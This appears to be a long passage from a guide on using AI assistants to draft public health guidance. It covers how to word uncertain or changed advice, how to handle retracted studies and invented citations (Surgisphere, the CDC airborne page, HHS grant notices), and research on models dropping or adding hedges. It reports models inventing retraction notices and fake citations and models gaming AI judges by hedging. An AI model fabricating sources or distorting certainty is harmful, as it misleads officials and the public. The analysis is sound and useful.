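When advice may well change, the draft should state how firm the advice is, what would change it and when the agency will review it. The experiments support stating the uncertainty, but none tested naming a trigger for change or giving a review date, so the case for those rests on reasoning. Naming a trigger should work much as giving a range did in the study by Stedtnitz and colleagues, by making the later change one of the outcomes readers expect. It is also more informative than "this advice may change", which could apply to any guidance. With a review date, readers know when to check again, and anyone who finds an old copy can see that it may be out of date.

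Here is a rewrite of the Surgeon General's February tweet:

> Please don't buy medical masks. Health workers need them and may run out. We don't yet know whether masks protect healthy people in public. If we learn that people without symptoms often spread the virus, we may advise covering your face. We will next review this advice on March 14.

The request is as firm as the original, but the reason given is now the shortage, which was reason enough. The claim about effectiveness is limited to what the evidence could support. The fourth sentence includes the discovery that changed the advice five weeks later. Officials could not have been sure of that in February, but they could have listed it as a possibility. The rewrite has 261 characters and Twitter allowed 280, so officials had room to say all this.

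### What to write after a change

A change notice should state what the agency said before, what it says now and why. Leaving out the old advice did not work for masks, because people remembered it and had to guess why it had changed. An agency could leave it out when a change is so minor that nobody would notice, since Gretton and colleagues found that drawing attention to change lowers people's opinion of the authorities.

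The reason has to match the cause:

| Cause | Example of a reason |
|---|---|
| New evidence | "Recent studies show that people without symptoms can spread the virus." |
| Changed circumstances | "A new variant spreads more easily, including among vaccinated people." |
| Changed priorities | "The medical evidence is the same, but we have given more weight to keeping children in school." |
| Correction of a mistake | "We said that masks do not protect the public. We did not have the evidence to say that." |

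If there was more than one cause, the notice should give each of them. A notice for 3 April 2020 might have read:

> We have changed our advice on face coverings. Until today we said healthy people did not need a mask unless they were caring for someone sick. We now advise you to wear a cloth covering in shops and other places where you can't stay 6 feet from other people. Recent studies show that people can spread the virus without symptoms, and a covering may help stop you from infecting others. We don't yet know how much it helps, but it is cheap and you can make one at home. We also advised against masks because health workers were running short of them. They still are, so we ask you to leave surgical masks and N-95s for them. Some officials said masks do not protect the public, but the evidence did not show that. We will review this advice by May 1.

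A drafting assistant cannot explain a change in advice from the new guidance alone. It needs the old advice, which an official or the tool's document search has to supply. Without it, the draft will probably resemble the CDC's actual page, which reads as though there had been no earlier advice. The assistant also needs the reason for the change. The new guidance may not include one, and a model can easily fill in "in light of new evidence" instead. If nobody has given the assistant the reason, it should leave a marked gap in the draft and ask the official.

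## Withdrawn studies, outdated guidance and invented citations

Advice sometimes has to change because of a problem with one of its sources. The source may be a published study or official statement that has been retracted (formally withdrawn). It may also be guidance that an agency has since replaced, or a publication that never existed. All of these look like ordinary references, but they need different corrections.

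| Problem | What happened | What the draft should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted study | A journal formally withdrew a paper | Stop using it as support and ask the assessors what the remaining evidence shows |
| Withdrawn official statement | An authority took back something it had published | Stop presenting it as the authority's position and find out what applies meanwhile |
| Superseded guidance | An authority replaced its advice with a newer version | Use the newer version, and mention the older one if the advice changed |
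| Invented citation | Nobody ever published the work | Delete the reference and treat the claim as unsupported until somebody finds real evidence |

### The Surgisphere paper

On 22 May 2020, The Lancet published an observational study of more than 96,000 COVID-19 patients. It found no benefit from the antimalarial drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, and linked them to more deaths and serious heart rhythm problems. The data came from Surgisphere, a company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors.

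When the paper appeared, the World Health Organization (WHO) was testing hydroxychloroquine in Solidarity, a large randomised trial. It decided to pause that part of the trial one day later, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Pauses Hydroxychloroquine Arm Of COVID-19 Clinical Trial*. A WHO spokesman said that the Lancet study "and other factors" had prompted the pause, according to a summary from the United Nations office in Geneva, *Bi-weekly press briefing 29 May 2020* (2020). The research unit MORU recounts that the British regulator also paused enrolment in COPCOV, a separate hydroxychloroquine trial. Pausing a trial is an easy precaution to take if a drug may be killing people, but it also delayed the research that could have tested the paper's claim.

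More than 100 clinicians and scientists soon questioned the data in an open letter, and in early June The Lancet published an expression of concern, a journal's warning that a paper is in doubt. The three authors from outside Surgisphere had commissioned an independent audit. CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* reports that the company refused to hand over the full data set, citing client agreements and confidentiality, so the auditors gave up. On 4 June the three authors asked the journal to retract the paper, writing that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity" of the data behind it.

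The authors did not say that anyone had made up the data or that the drug was safe, and a draft reporting the retraction should not say so either.

WHO had already restarted the hydroxychloroquine arm on 3 June. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, explained that the trial's safety committee had reviewed the available data on deaths and found no reason to change the trial, according to Rev's transcript, *World Health Organization (WHO) Coronavirus Press Conference June 3* (2020). A drafting assistant given only the main events could easily write "WHO resumed the trial because the study was retracted", which gets both the order and the reason wrong.

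Two weeks later, WHO stopped testing hydroxychloroquine in Solidarity for good. Results from Solidarity and a British trial, Recovery, showed that it did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. The retracted paper was therefore right that the drug had no benefit, at least for these patients, even though nobody could rely on its data. Retracting a paper removes evidence for its claims but does not show that they are false.

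WHO recorded the decision fairly well on its trial page, *“Solidarity” clinical trial for COVID-19 treatments* (2020). It dated the update, named the evidence, and explained that it had removed hydroxychloroquine from the list of treatments because that part of the trial had stopped. It also said that the decision did not cover using the drug to prevent infection. However, the update did not mention the pause in May or the restart in June, so readers who remembered the earlier news could not have used it to work out what had happened.

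A bad data set can also affect more than one paper. On the same day as the Lancet retraction, the New England Journal of Medicine retracted a study that used Surgisphere data, at its authors' request. When a journal retracts a paper over its data, a drafting assistant should therefore look for other sources that used the same data.

Studies can be retracted for reasons other than unreliable data. In May 2024 BMJ Public Health published a study that counted more than three million excess deaths in 47 Western countries between 2020 and 2022. Some vaccine sceptics used it to argue that vaccines had probably killed millions, according to Scientific American's *Major COVID study that fueled vaccine skepticism retracted over ‘misinformation’*. The journal later retracted the study, concluding that its discussion of the causes of death lacked rigour and included misinformation. BMJ Group, the publisher,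 says three authors' institution investigated and found no evidence that they had fabricated or falsified data.

The publisher had posted an expression of concern in June 2024 and received the institution's findings in May 2025, so the paper was in doubt for at least 11 months before its retraction. A tool that checks only for retractions would have passed it throughout that time.

### The CDC page on airborne spread

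On Friday 18 September 2020 the CDC changed its web page on how COVID-19 spreads. It now said that the virus spread mainly when people breathed in droplets and small particles, such as those in aerosols. It also said there was growing evidence that these particles could stay in the air and travel more than 6 feet. Much of the advice at the time relied on keeping 6 feet apart.

The CDC removed the text the following Monday and restored the older version, which emphasised close contact. It said in a note on the page that a draft of proposed changes had been "posted in error" and that it was still updating its advice on airborne spread.

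The note accurately described the status of the text but didn't explain whether the CDC thought the science was wrong or had published too early. On 5 October the agency published a revised page that kept part of the withdrawn text and toned down the rest. The agency acknowledged that the virus can sometimes spread through the air to people more than 6 feet away, especially in enclosed spaces with poor ventilation, but still described close contact as the most common route.

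For those two weeks, both "The CDC says the virus spreads mainly through the air" and "The CDC has rejected airborne spread" would have misreported the agency's position. An assistant working from a copy saved over the weekend would probably have made the first mistake, and nothing in the copy would have revealed it.

A clearer note might have read:

> On Friday we posted draft text about how the virus spreads through the air. We had not finished reviewing it, so we have taken it down. We are still assessing how often people catch the virus from more than 6 feet away. Until we finish, please keep following our current advice to stay 6 feet from others and wear a mask.

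This tells readers what the CDC withdrew, why, what it has not yet decided and what they should do in the meantime.

### Whether language models notice retractions

A drafting tool could ask its model whether a paper had been retracted if models reliably knew. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this with three open-weight models, which people can download and run offline. He chose 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. All were retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so that data had a good chance of including news of the retractions. He gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted.

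GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). Asking all three would not have helped much, because they tended to recognise the same papers. Together, they recognised 36 and missed the other 125 (78%).

Given the titles and abstracts of unretracted papers, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of about 48,800 usable answers.

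These rates make it possible to estimate how much a model's answer is worth. Let *r* be the share of cited papers that journals have retracted, *s* the share of those that the model recognises, and *f* the share of sound papers it wrongly calls retracted. The chance that a paper is retracted after the model has cleared it is

*r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)].

Across the three models, about 15% of retracted papers are flagged (*s*), and about 0.06% of other papers are wrongly flagged (*f*). Suppose journals have retracted 10 in every 10,000 of the papers an agency might cite. Among papers that the model clears, about 8.5 in every 10,000 have still been retracted, so clearance is almost no evidence that a paper hasn't been retracted.

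A model's report that a paper has been retracted is more informative. With the same numbers, about one in five of the papers it flags really are retracted, though the share would be lower for obscure papers. Thelwall suggests that mistaken claims of retraction seem safe to ignore, but a drafting tool cannot identify the mistaken ones in advance, so it should look up every flagged paper.

Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong. Gemma 3's explanation for the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper included "data fabrication". The official notice instead listed inaccurate descriptions of the materials, measurements and data processing, and concerns about the reliability of some data. An agency that published the model's version would be accusing named scientists of fraud. Models also invented whole retraction notices for sound papers,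 with a journal, volume number and list of supposedly plagiarised articles.

The models seem to have relied mostly on the text they were given. When they denied a retraction, they often gave as the reason that the title and abstract didn't mention one. The set of supposedly sound papers accidentally included three whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When the models received the full text of these papers, they answered correctly in eight of nine cases. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that software should look up each paper's status and add it to the text the model reads.

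Officials who ask an AI assistant to draft guidance may not think to ask about retractions. Thelwall and colleagues tested a similar situation in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025). They asked a small version of ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers, 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction.

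Larger or newer models may recognize more retracted studies from their training, and models with web search can check for retractions. But no model's training covers retractions that happened after it ended.

### Knowledge of current guidance

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has tested what language models know about official advice. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called PubHealthBench from 687 British government documents. One model wrote questions from passages that contained recommendations, and another helped filter out faulty questions. The final benchmark has 8,090 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and six wrong ones. Experts checked a sample of 800 and judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid.

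The researchers gave 24 models these questions without web search or documents to consult. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o1 scored over 90%. GPT-4.5 did especially well on guidance written for the public, scoring 96.1%. Five people who were not public health specialists scored 88% on a sample of the questions, using search engines and spending up to about two minutes per question.

When the models had to write their own answers to 760 of the questions, none scored above 75%. Another model marked the answers for consistency with the official text. These scores are the more relevant ones for drafting, because a model writing a health notice has no list of options. It has to recall the right advice and leave out anything that conflicts with it, which is harder than recognising the right advice.

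These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better on the benchmark. But Harris and colleagues left out questions about withdrawn guidance, which is sensible in a test of current knowledge, so even a high score does not show whether a model would repeat old advice. Another test could use guidance that has changed, include the old advice as one of the wrong answers, and count how often the model chooses it.

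Gemma 3 27B, the one model included in both this test and the retraction test, answered 82.7% of the multiple-choice guidance questions correctly but recognised only 16% of the retracted papers. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if models learn what documents contain much better than whether those documents are still valid.

### Citations that never existed

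In May 2025 the White House published the MAHA ("Make America Healthy Again") Report, an assessment of children's health led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The Washington Post found references that appeared to be AI-generated, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026). At least 21 of the 522 footnotes in the first version linked to dead pages, and several of the studies it cited did not exist.

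The dead links are weaker evidence of a problem than the missing studies, because websites often move or delete real pages. An assistant that finds a dead link should search for the work elsewhere before it calls the citation invented.

HHS had a similar problem a year later. In June 2026 it published two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required programmes to teach "body literacy", a loosely defined idea about understanding how a healthy body works. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued, and on 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper of the US District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the new policy. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), he wrote that the notices cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" attached to them, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

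The notices cited seven articles on the subject. Two seemed to be completely invented. Three others were not in the journals named, though other journals had published articles with similar titles. A drafter can sometimes fix the second kind of error by finding the real article, but only after reading it to check whether it supports the claim.

This count comes from a declaration by the plaintiffs, which Cooper quoted. HealthDay attributed it to Cooper himself and wrote in its headline that the judge "finds" HHS used fake sources. In his preliminary ruling, Cooper wrote that the sources "appear" not to exist. HealthDay's headline also described the grants as "spared for now", but Cooper had declined to reinstate those that HHS had already cancelled. An assistant relying only on the news report might tell a county health department that its funding was safe.

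Cooper also based the ruling on findings that the requirements were probably too vague, ran counter to the evidence and departed from earlier policy without acknowledging the change. The case continued into September, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker.

Nobody has established in court that AI produced these references. Whether it did matters little when checking a draft, since people can invent or garble citations too. Checking that a study exists is also not enough, because a draft can misstate what a real study found. *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (Geigner, 2026) describes a June 2025 HHS report on COVID-19 vaccines that misrepresented what some of its cited studies showed.

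### Checks while drafting

A drafting assistant should check every source that supports a claim, using live databases and web pages instead of the model's memory:

1. Look the source up in a publication index, and compare the title, authors, journal and year. This would have caught all five of the faulty references in the grant notices.
2. Check whether the publisher has retracted it, withdrawn it or issued an expression of concern. Record the stated reason in the publisher's words.
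3. For official guidance, open the current page and record its date and version. If the tool is working from a saved copy, compare the two.
4. Link each claim to the passage that supports it, so that a reviewer can read both together.

The fourth check takes the most human time, because somebody has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. It is also the only check that could catch a real study cited for something it does not show.

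Tools that search a document library may also retrieve a passage from a withdrawn document without the label "withdrawn", because the label may appear only in the document's first passage. Harris and colleagues dealt with a related problem by attaching the document's headings to every passage. A drafting tool could attach the document's date, version and status in the same way.

If a check fails, the assistant should leave a visible note in the draft, such as "[I could not find this study. Please supply a source or remove the claim.]" It should not quietly substitute another reference, because the official may need to reconsider the claim.

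### When a source fails after publication

A source can pass every check and fail less than two weeks later, as the Surgisphere paper would have done. An agency therefore needs to keep the links between claims and sources after it publishes. When a journal retracts a paper, software can then list every page that relied on it. (Regular audits can catch cases that this misses.)

The assessors should next judge the evidence again without the failed source. If the certainty stays the same, the advice can stay, with a short note that the agency has removed the source. If the certainty falls, the agency has to weaken the wording, for example from "reduces" to "may reduce". If no evidence is left, the agency should withdraw the claim. It may still keep the recommendation if it has other good reasons, such as low cost or the danger of waiting.

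Suppose that a health agency had warned the public about hydroxychloroquine on the strength of the Lancet paper alone. After the retraction, its assistant might draft this:

> On 26 May we said that hydroxychloroquine raises the risk of death in people with COVID-19. We have withdrawn that statement. The study behind it has been retracted because its authors could not confirm that the data were reliable. This does not mean that the drug is safe or works against COVID-19. Trials are still testing it. We still advise against taking hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 unless you are taking part in a trial.

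The notice follows the usual form for announcing a change, but it also has to make clear that the retraction is not good news about the drug. By late June the agency could have replaced "Trials are still testing it" with the finding that the drug did not reduce deaths among hospital patients.

An invented citation needs a blunter correction, because there was never any evidence to withdraw:

> An earlier version of this page cited a study that does not exist. We have removed the citation. We looked for other evidence that this programme reduces teenage pregnancy and found none, so we have also removed that claim.

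The assistant should write the last sentence only if someone has done the search. Otherwise it should say that the agency is looking for evidence and has taken the claim down in the meantime.

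## How language models remove and add hedges

A draft can cite sound, current sources and still misstate how certain their findings are. Researchers have measured how often language models introduce such errors in scientific, journalistic and medical text. None of the main studies used official guidance, but they tested tasks that officials also give drafting assistants, such as summarising papers and simplifying medical language.

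### Four distortions of one sentence

Suppose an evidence review contains this invented sentence:

> In one trial of 212 care home residents, a daily saline nasal spray may have shortened colds by about a day.

A model could distort it in at least four ways:

| Distortion | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | "In one trial of 212 care home residents, a daily saline nasal spray shortened colds by about a day." |
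| Overgeneralisation | "A daily saline nasal spray may shorten colds by about a day." |
| Description turned into advice | "In one trial of 212 care home residents, a daily saline nasal spray may have shortened colds by about a day, so residents should use one." |
| Unsupported qualification | "In one trial of 212 care home residents, a daily saline nasal spray may have shortened colds by about a day, but it may not be safe in the long term." |

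The overgeneralised version omits that the finding comes from a single trial of people who are probably older and frailer than the readers. A reviewer who only looks for missing hedges would pass it because it still contains "may". The version with advice adds a recommendation that no panel has made. The unsupported qualification raises a safety worry that appears nowhere in the source, even though it sounds responsible.

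Removing a hedge makes a sentence sound confident rather than neutral. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the openings of an AI system's answers to hard trivia questions. They relied on a plain opening such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on an explicitly confident one. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

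### Findings stated too broadly

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the largest study of overgeneralisation. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and the rest were of 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a quantity, used the present tense or recommended an action. They compared each summary with its source, but did not count a broad conclusion in the source as an error or judge whether the evidence supported it.

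LLaMA 3.3 summarised a study in which weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Its summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and the conclusion it summarised had not mentioned safety.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of each model's 100 summaries contained one, for each of two requests. One request asked only for a summary, and the other also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

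| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model that received both requests except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it raised the odds by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one.

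The Claude models did best, and none differed significantly from the abstracts, although the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet only narrowly missed significance. Forty of its summaries contained broad conclusions.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as chatbots being five times more likely to oversimplify, but odds are not the same as frequencies. LLaMA 3.3's results on the medical abstracts show the difference. Its summaries contained broad conclusions 89% of the time, compared with 20% for the abstracts, which is about 4.5 times as often. The odds ratio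 is much larger:

(89/11) / (20/80) ≈ 32.

The models' summaries therefore contained broad conclusions more often than the experts' did, but less than five times as often. The experts were also specialists writing for other doctors, so summaries from a university press office might have been a less demanding comparison.

Some of the counted changes were minor. In one example, the source reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated", a change that would lead few readers to act differently. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the changes for four older models. In every condition for those models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed past tense to present. The study is good evidence that models broaden claims, but its percentages do not show how often a summary would mislead a patient.

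### Hedges that disappear

Newer models have replaced all ten of these. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested more recent ones and measured changes in both directions. If *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source).

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero.

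The researchers could not measure *c* directly from the text, so they had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each pair of texts without being told which was the original. It judged every pair twice, once in each order. They also asked 129 people to judge pairs from a set of 240. People often disagreed (their agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.4 mini matched the average opinion better than a typical person did, so it is a reasonable judge, but small differences between models may not be meaningful.

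The source texts were 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Even when asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, five models changed its certainty in 38% to 64% of cases. The next table covers eight models on two tasks, rewriting a scientific finding as New York Times news and paraphrasing an X-ray report. Each "less certain" figure is the total distortion rate minus the "more certain" figure.

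| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-ray: more certain | X-ray: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
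| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Most of the models raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 did the reverse in news writing. An agency therefore cannot assume that its model tends to overstate certainty. Buying a larger model does not reliably help either, since Claude's news rewrites improved with model size but GPT's did not.

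Part of the distortion may come from models imitating news writing, which normally drops some hedges. But in published news stories about the same findings, journalists changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other material and goals.

A draft may also go through a model more than once, for example to summarise the evidence, write the notice and shorten it. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the distortion came in the first round. With X-ray reports it kept growing, and the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts that sounded surer than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. Each new version should therefore start from the source, or at least be compared with it.

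In whole abstracts, the five models distorted 15% to 25% of the claims they kept, and they increased certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. Those figures are more tentative because the researchers had not checked the document-level judge against people in the same way.

Medical records contain far more hedges than abstracts do. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tracked individual hedges as language models rewrote such records. Their benchmark has 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 marked phrases, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia", sorted into five levels from a clear "no" to a condition doctors only plan to check for. Three models (GPT OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) wrote either a summary for clinicians or a plain version for patients. Each task had a basic prompt and a guarded one, which told the model to add nothing and to keep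 uncertain statements uncertain.

The table shows what happened to conditions that were still in the rewritten text. The ranges cover the three models.

| Task and prompt | Same level as source | Became definite | Hedged more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician summary, basic | 43–46% | 38–42% | about 2% |
| Clinician summary, guarded | 56–63% | 24–29% | about 2% |
| Patient version, basic | 34–39% | 43–45% | 1–2% |
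| Patient version, guarded | 43–48% | 34–40% | 1–2% |

Models also left out many conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5's basic patient versions kept about 33 of every 100 conditions marked in the source. About 11 of those 33 had their original level of certainty, and about 15 had become definite.

These rates look much worse than those of Belem and colleagues for X-ray reports, but the two studies measured different things. About 35% of the marked phrases in the clinical benchmark are denials, such as "no evidence of", rather than hedges. The marked phrases also come from a fixed list of clinical terms. If the scoring missed everyday equivalents such as "we can't tell yet", it would count some hedges as lost when the model had only reworded them, and this would affect patient versions most. The strong tendency towards certainty is more convincing than the exact percentages.

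### Qualifications that appear

The tendency to remove hedges is not universal, as GPT-5.4's news writing suggests. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite fault, adding unsupported hedges. They asked 12 models to revise each of 77 paragraphs, drawn from 20 computer science papers that predated ChatGPT, to hold up under peer review. A model then coded the revisions, marking every qualification that had no basis in the original paragraph and recording what happened to each original claim.

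GPT-4o softened 15% of the claims, GPT-5.5 softened 28% and GPT-6 Astra softened 38%. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9%, for example by replacing the authors' explanation of a result with a statement that the comparisons did not establish that explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the authors' originals.

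The number of unsupported qualifications that models added depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added more than the authors had written. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added them at about 80% of the level it reached when asked to prepare for peer review. An official who asks an assistant to "improve the wording" may therefore get a very different draft from one who asks it to "make sure this is accurate".

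But some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students compared a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and both considered 13 of those warranted and only one unnecessary. The qualifications were less useful. Of 60 that three models added, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

Four other PhD students found GPT-6 Astra's defensive versions harder to read than its polished ones. They also rated the authors as sounding less certain in the defensive versions, with an average of 3.38 out of 5 compared with 4.35. Four readers are too few to generalize from, and a computer science paper is very different from a flu notice. Even so, an agency that uses a recent GPT model to check its drafts should look for hedges the model has added as well as hedges that are missing, because added caution can create false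 doubt about well-supported health advice.

### Why models change the certainty

A common explanation for models' overconfidence is that developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer confident answers. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually collects people's ratings of alternative answers and trains the model to produce the kind they rate higher. Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after this training and examined the ratings. They traced much of the overconfidence to the training and found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

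That is good evidence about how 2023 models answered questions, but it does not show that preference training makes models drop hedges when they rewrite somebody else's text. Peters and Chin-Yee provide weak evidence for this from a single model: ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview that may have had less of this training, overgeneralised less than ChatGPT-4o. Preference training cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly all chat models go through some form of it and their results still differ widely.

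Preference training can also make models hedge more. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a small model that describes images was trained on ratings from an AI judge. It then used "seems to be" and similar phrases about four times as often as before, and "appears to be" about twice as often. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, cuts the reward by about 10% for each excess hedge because a model could otherwise get a higher rating from its judge by hedging.

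AI judges also seem to give scientific writing higher scores when it contains hedges. In Liao and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers scored the defensive paragraphs higher than the polished ones. When another model deleted only the unsupported qualifications, the overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Some of that fall may reflect lost content, since the edited versions were shorter. If developers use similar judges in training, models could learn to add qualifications that readers don't need. This is a plausible explanation for defensive writing, but Liao and colleagues could not observe how OpenAI trained its models.

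Models may also copy the conventions of the genre they are asked to write in. Belem and colleagues noticed that in news rewrites, Claude and Gemini adopted phrases such as "Scientists have discovered," which present a tentative result as settled. Models may also add hedges when asked to write a review or journal article, because people write those more cautiously than news.

Belem and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with each scientific claim, and found no meaningful relationship between the answers and whether the models' rewrites made the claim more or less certain. This result did not support the simpler explanation that a model strengthens claims it has learned to treat as true. They also found that the shorter length of the rewrites did not fully explain the gain in certainty.

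*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If drafting assistants do the same, they would leave out uncertainty in the emergencies where an agency has the least evidence.

### Plain language and hedges

Simplifying a text can also remove hedges, but it does not have to make the text more certain. Du and colleagues found that patient versions lost more hedges than clinician summaries. But in the X-ray tests by Belem and colleagues, four of the five models distorted certainty less when they simplified a sentence for a patient than when they paraphrased it. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, changed the certainty in 20% of simplified sentences and 29% of paraphrases.

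A hedge usually costs little in readability. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, a common measure, estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The sentence "A saline nasal spray shortens colds by about a day" has a reading grade of 4.8. Changing "shortens" to "may shorten" leaves the grade at 4.8. Adding a second sentence, "This comes from one trial in care homes", lowers the grade to about 3 because the new sentence is short and uses simple words. The formula doesn't measure meaning, but these grades show that an agency can meet a reading-level target without deleting its caveats.

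*A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026) reports that readers from other scientific fields found GPT-4o mini's simplified summaries easier to understand than the originals in 73 of 92 comparisons. Computer scientists then edited summaries to preserve technical terms and the strength of the claims. The edited versions had a slightly higher reading grade level than the model's (13.0 compared with 12.1). The technical terms could easily account for that difference, and nobody tested whether readers found the edited versions harder.

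Readers also distinguish between hedges. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked people how best to report a significant finding about a treatment. Of the human participants, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the unhedged "XYZ is an effective treatment". Many disliked "might" as too vague. ChatGPT-5 most often chose the unhedged sentence (52% of the time), and its responses sometimes included the justification that this wording was easiest for non-experts.

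Most of the participants had graduate degrees, but the preference was similar across levels of expertise. The study measured preference, not understanding, and some people worried that "suggests" makes a finding sound weaker than it is. Still, the preference fits the glasses trials, where a plain statement of low certainty worked better than official phrases that relied on "may".

Informative hedges can usually be written in plain language, but they are harder to keep when a text must be short. Saying who took part in a study, or why the evidence is weak, takes another sentence, and a model told to halve the text may cut that sentence.

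### What prompts can fix

Telling a model to be accurate is a poor way to correct its hedging. In 2025 this instruction made most models overgeneralise more, and in 2026 it made GPT-6 Astra add doubts. Telling a model to hedge everything is no better. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested this on two small models by telling them to use words such as "may" and "might" instead of stating facts directly. Both models' answers became about 26% worse on the paper's measure. In public guidance, such an instruction would also weaken claims that need no hedge.

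More specific instructions can reduce distortion. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add no unsupported content and keep the original certainty. Averaged across five models, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases in certainty. That is an improvement on average, but understating a claim on one page does not correct an overstated claim on another.

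The guarded prompt in the clinical study had a similar effect. It helped every model on both tasks, but at least a third of the conditions in patient versions still became definite.

Adjusting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, is not a reliable fix either. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, where the model nearly always picks the most likely next word fragment, than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more certainty distortion at 0 than at 1. The two studies used different models and measured different faults, so an agency would need to test the setting on its own tool.

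A sensible instruction for a drafting assistant would name each distortion separately:

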